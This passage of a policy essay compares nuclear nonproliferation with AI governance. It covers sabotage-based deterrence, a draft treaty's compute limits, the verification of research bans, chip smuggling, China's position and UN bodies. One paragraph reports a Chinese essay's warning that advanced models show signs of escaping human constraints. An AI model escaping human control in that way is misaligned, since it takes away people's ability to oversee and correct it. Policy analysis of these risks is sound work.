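A crash program would also alarm other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that rivals would not stay passive while the United States built a system that could dominate them. The program could not stay hidden, because satellites can see a data center of the size it would need. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred the American bomb project from gaps in physics journals alone, and Chinese analysts would have far more evidence.

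### Nonproliferation without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a strategy that combines deterrence, nonproliferation and economic competition. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Their strategy borrows from the nuclear age but doesn't begin with a treaty.

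Under a proposed deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and quiet cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centers. The threat is meant to keep every government from trying. This deterrent has a weakness that nuclear deterrence does not, because a missile launch is easy to recognize and states have not agreed on what counts as a bid for superintelligence. An ordinary commercial training run might qualify. A government could attack too early, or miss a breakthrough in method that needed no new facilities.

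The nonproliferation part is aimed at terrorists and rogue states, whom threats of this kind won't deter. It has three layers of protection:

- Governments would know where every advanced AI chip is. They would license sales, check that chips stay where the buyer said, and possibly build location checks into the chips.
- Developers would guard weights and sensitive research as intelligence agencies guard secrets.
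- Companies would build safeguards into the models and find out who is using the most dangerous abilities.

The United States and China could both do this out of self-interest, since neither gains if a terrorist group gets help with a virus. That makes the plan easier to start than a treaty. The plan also leaves both countries free to keep building stronger AI, restrained only by the fear of sabotage.

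### A treaty to stop large training runs

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft that cites the Invention Secrecy Act as a precedent. Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development while people continued to use existing models. Scher, who co-wrote the draft, later examined how to verify limits on research.

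The draft sets its limits by the number of calculations used to train a model. The table also gives the time 16 H100 chips would need to reach each limit, assuming that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40 percent of that capacity.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No special permission | Up to 18 days |
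| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed, with monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 5 years |

A further limit of 10²³ operations applies to additional training of a finished model. These limits are low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times the limit for initial training to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

Under the draft's hardware rule, anyone who owns a connected group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to register it and move it to a monitored site. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory and check what registered chips were doing. A country that suspected a hidden site could pass its evidence to the coalition's technical body, which could ask for an inspection at short notice. If a violator refused to stop, other members could take measures against it, up to disabling its equipment.

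The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members a similar right to inspect suspected sites since 1997, and none of them has ever used it. A government might be more willing to use that right if it believed, as the institute does, that superintelligence could kill everyone. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, but some people are trying to create it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, October 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

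### Can anyone verify a ban on research?

The draft's ban on research follows from its limits on training. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year, close to what Epoch AI has estimated for language models in the past. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need a twenty-seventh of that in three years:

10²⁴ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²²

Sixteen H100s could do that in about ten weeks, in a facility exempt from registration. Regulators could lower the hardware limit at the same pace, but after three years it would be little more than half an H100, and gaming computers would soon need to be registered. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make training more efficient, spread it across ordinary computers, or otherwise bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.

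Inspectors can check for large computing clusters because they need a lot of electricity and cooling and contain chips from a handful of factories. The rule is also simple, since an unregistered cluster is a violation whatever its owner says it is for. Lilienthal's consultants wanted to treat uranium enrichment the same way in 1946. Rules for research can't be as clear, because the same mathematics might make a language model cheaper to train and a weather forecast faster to run, and a researcher may not know which it will do until it works.

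The draft relies mainly on watching people. Inspectors would interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects, track where they were employed, and place auditors in the riskiest organizations. Members would protect whistleblowers. These methods might well expose a secret program with hundreds of staff, since it would have to hire well-known people who would then stop appearing at conferences and in journals, but they would rarely detect two people working privately on a good idea.

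Those two friends still need chips to test whether the idea works on a large model. Anyone who hands the research to AI needs them too, because thousands of AI agents running experiments use a great deal of computing power. Microsoft's framework similarly proposes limits that tighten as AI does more of the research without human direction. Chip restrictions would therefore enforce much of a research ban, and the direct ban would mainly stop open teaching, publication and funding.

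A treaty that forbade publication would raise the free speech problem that has troubled American officials since the 1970s, because the Constitution limits what a treaty can require the US government to do to its own citizens. If two governments signed in good faith, each could be reasonably sure that the other had no large program, but neither could know whether someone had found a method that needed far fewer resources and kept it secret.

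### Where chips resemble uranium

The comparison between chips and uranium is strongest in manufacturing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control AI through computing power: large data centers are hard to hide, sellers can refuse a customer (which nobody can do with a published idea), officials can count chips, and very few companies make them. There are far more uranium mines than leading chip suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC uses them to make most of the leading AI chips.

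The comparison between plutonium and training chips is weaker once the first bomb or model exists. Each additional bomb needs its own plutonium, but the chips that trained one model can be reused to train another, while copies of the first run elsewhere on much less hardware. Counting plutonium therefore limits the number of bombs, whereas counting training chips limits only how many groups can make a powerful model from scratch. That limit no longer matters for a model that has been leaked or openly released.

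AI chips are also tracked much less precisely than nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant amount. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. An inspector with that much uncertainty could not tell whether a country had enough chips for one large data center or several.

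Unlike uranium enrichment, AI computing can be done over the internet. Chinese AI companies have been able to rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this route. It requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applies to the hardware, so Commerce may not have to settle whether using a computer remotely counts as an export, the question that made its June order against Anthropic so doubtful.

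The rule will show how much the US can limit Chinese AI development by restricting access to chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would slow the company considerably but not stop it. Enforcement will depend on data center owners knowing who their customers are, because a Chinese company could rent through a firm registered elsewhere. Microsoft therefore wants cloud providers to find out who ultimately controls each account.

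### China's position

Chinese officials object more to American control of the chokepoint than to control itself. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which the Foreign Ministry published in October 2023, opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to cut countries off from AI supplies. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) supports open-source development and sharing AI with poorer countries. Open weights serve Chinese interests because they win foreign users for companies that have fewer chips to run a service.

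But the Chinese government still has legal tools to keep a model in the country if it decides the model is too dangerous or too valuable to share. Since August 2020, companies have needed a license to export some AI methods, including systems that recommend content to each user. Chinese regulators' *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) also warns that open models can pass on their flaws and make it easier for criminals to build harmful ones.

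In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Its stated purposes are to promote cooperation on innovation, help countries that are behind, and coordinate rules. The proposal does not include inspectors or limits on training, so the organization would be closer to a development agency than to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

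In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. That same month, China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation, with safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

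The Party's own journal would be unlikely to print an essay whose view its leaders rejected, although an essay is not a negotiating position. The essay at least weakens the common American argument that China would never take the danger seriously. Even if both countries agreed on the danger, they would still face the problem that sank the Baruch Plan. The United States has more advanced chips and somewhat better models, so a freeze at present levels would preserve its lead, and Chinese leaders could suspect that this was its purpose. Americans would worry that a freeze gave China time to build its own chips.

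### What the UN can do

The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, but neither has regulatory power. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve as individuals and summarize the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

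As of December 2026, neither the UN's scientific panel on AI nor its Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the authority to enter a laboratory, demand a company's test results, count chips or punish a state. The panel cannot recommend particular policies. Both are limited to civilian uses of AI, which excludes much of what a treaty on security-sensitive code would have to cover, including military hacking. The Security Council could in principle impose binding rules, but the United States and China can each veto them.

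The panel could still help, because countries that don't trust each other's evidence might accept a shared account of what models can do. But it would have to rely on what companies and governments chose to reveal, and it lacks American support. The Assembly approved the list of panel members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council the previous September that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

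Smith takes a more hopeful example from aviation, where countries agreed on common safety standards and airlines everywhere follow them. Airlines have a strong reason to comply, since a plane that doesn't meet the standards can't land abroad. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar incentive based on access to chips. An international agency would certify each country's rules for advanced AI, and members would sell advanced chips only to countries that passed. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most powerful models together in a public-private project, so the plan combines an inspectorate with a version of the state program.

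The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain, offering civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted inspection. Belfield's version could appeal to the many countries that have no prospect of making advanced chips themselves. It offers less to China, which is building its own chip industry and would have less reason to accept the conditions as it replaced more imports.
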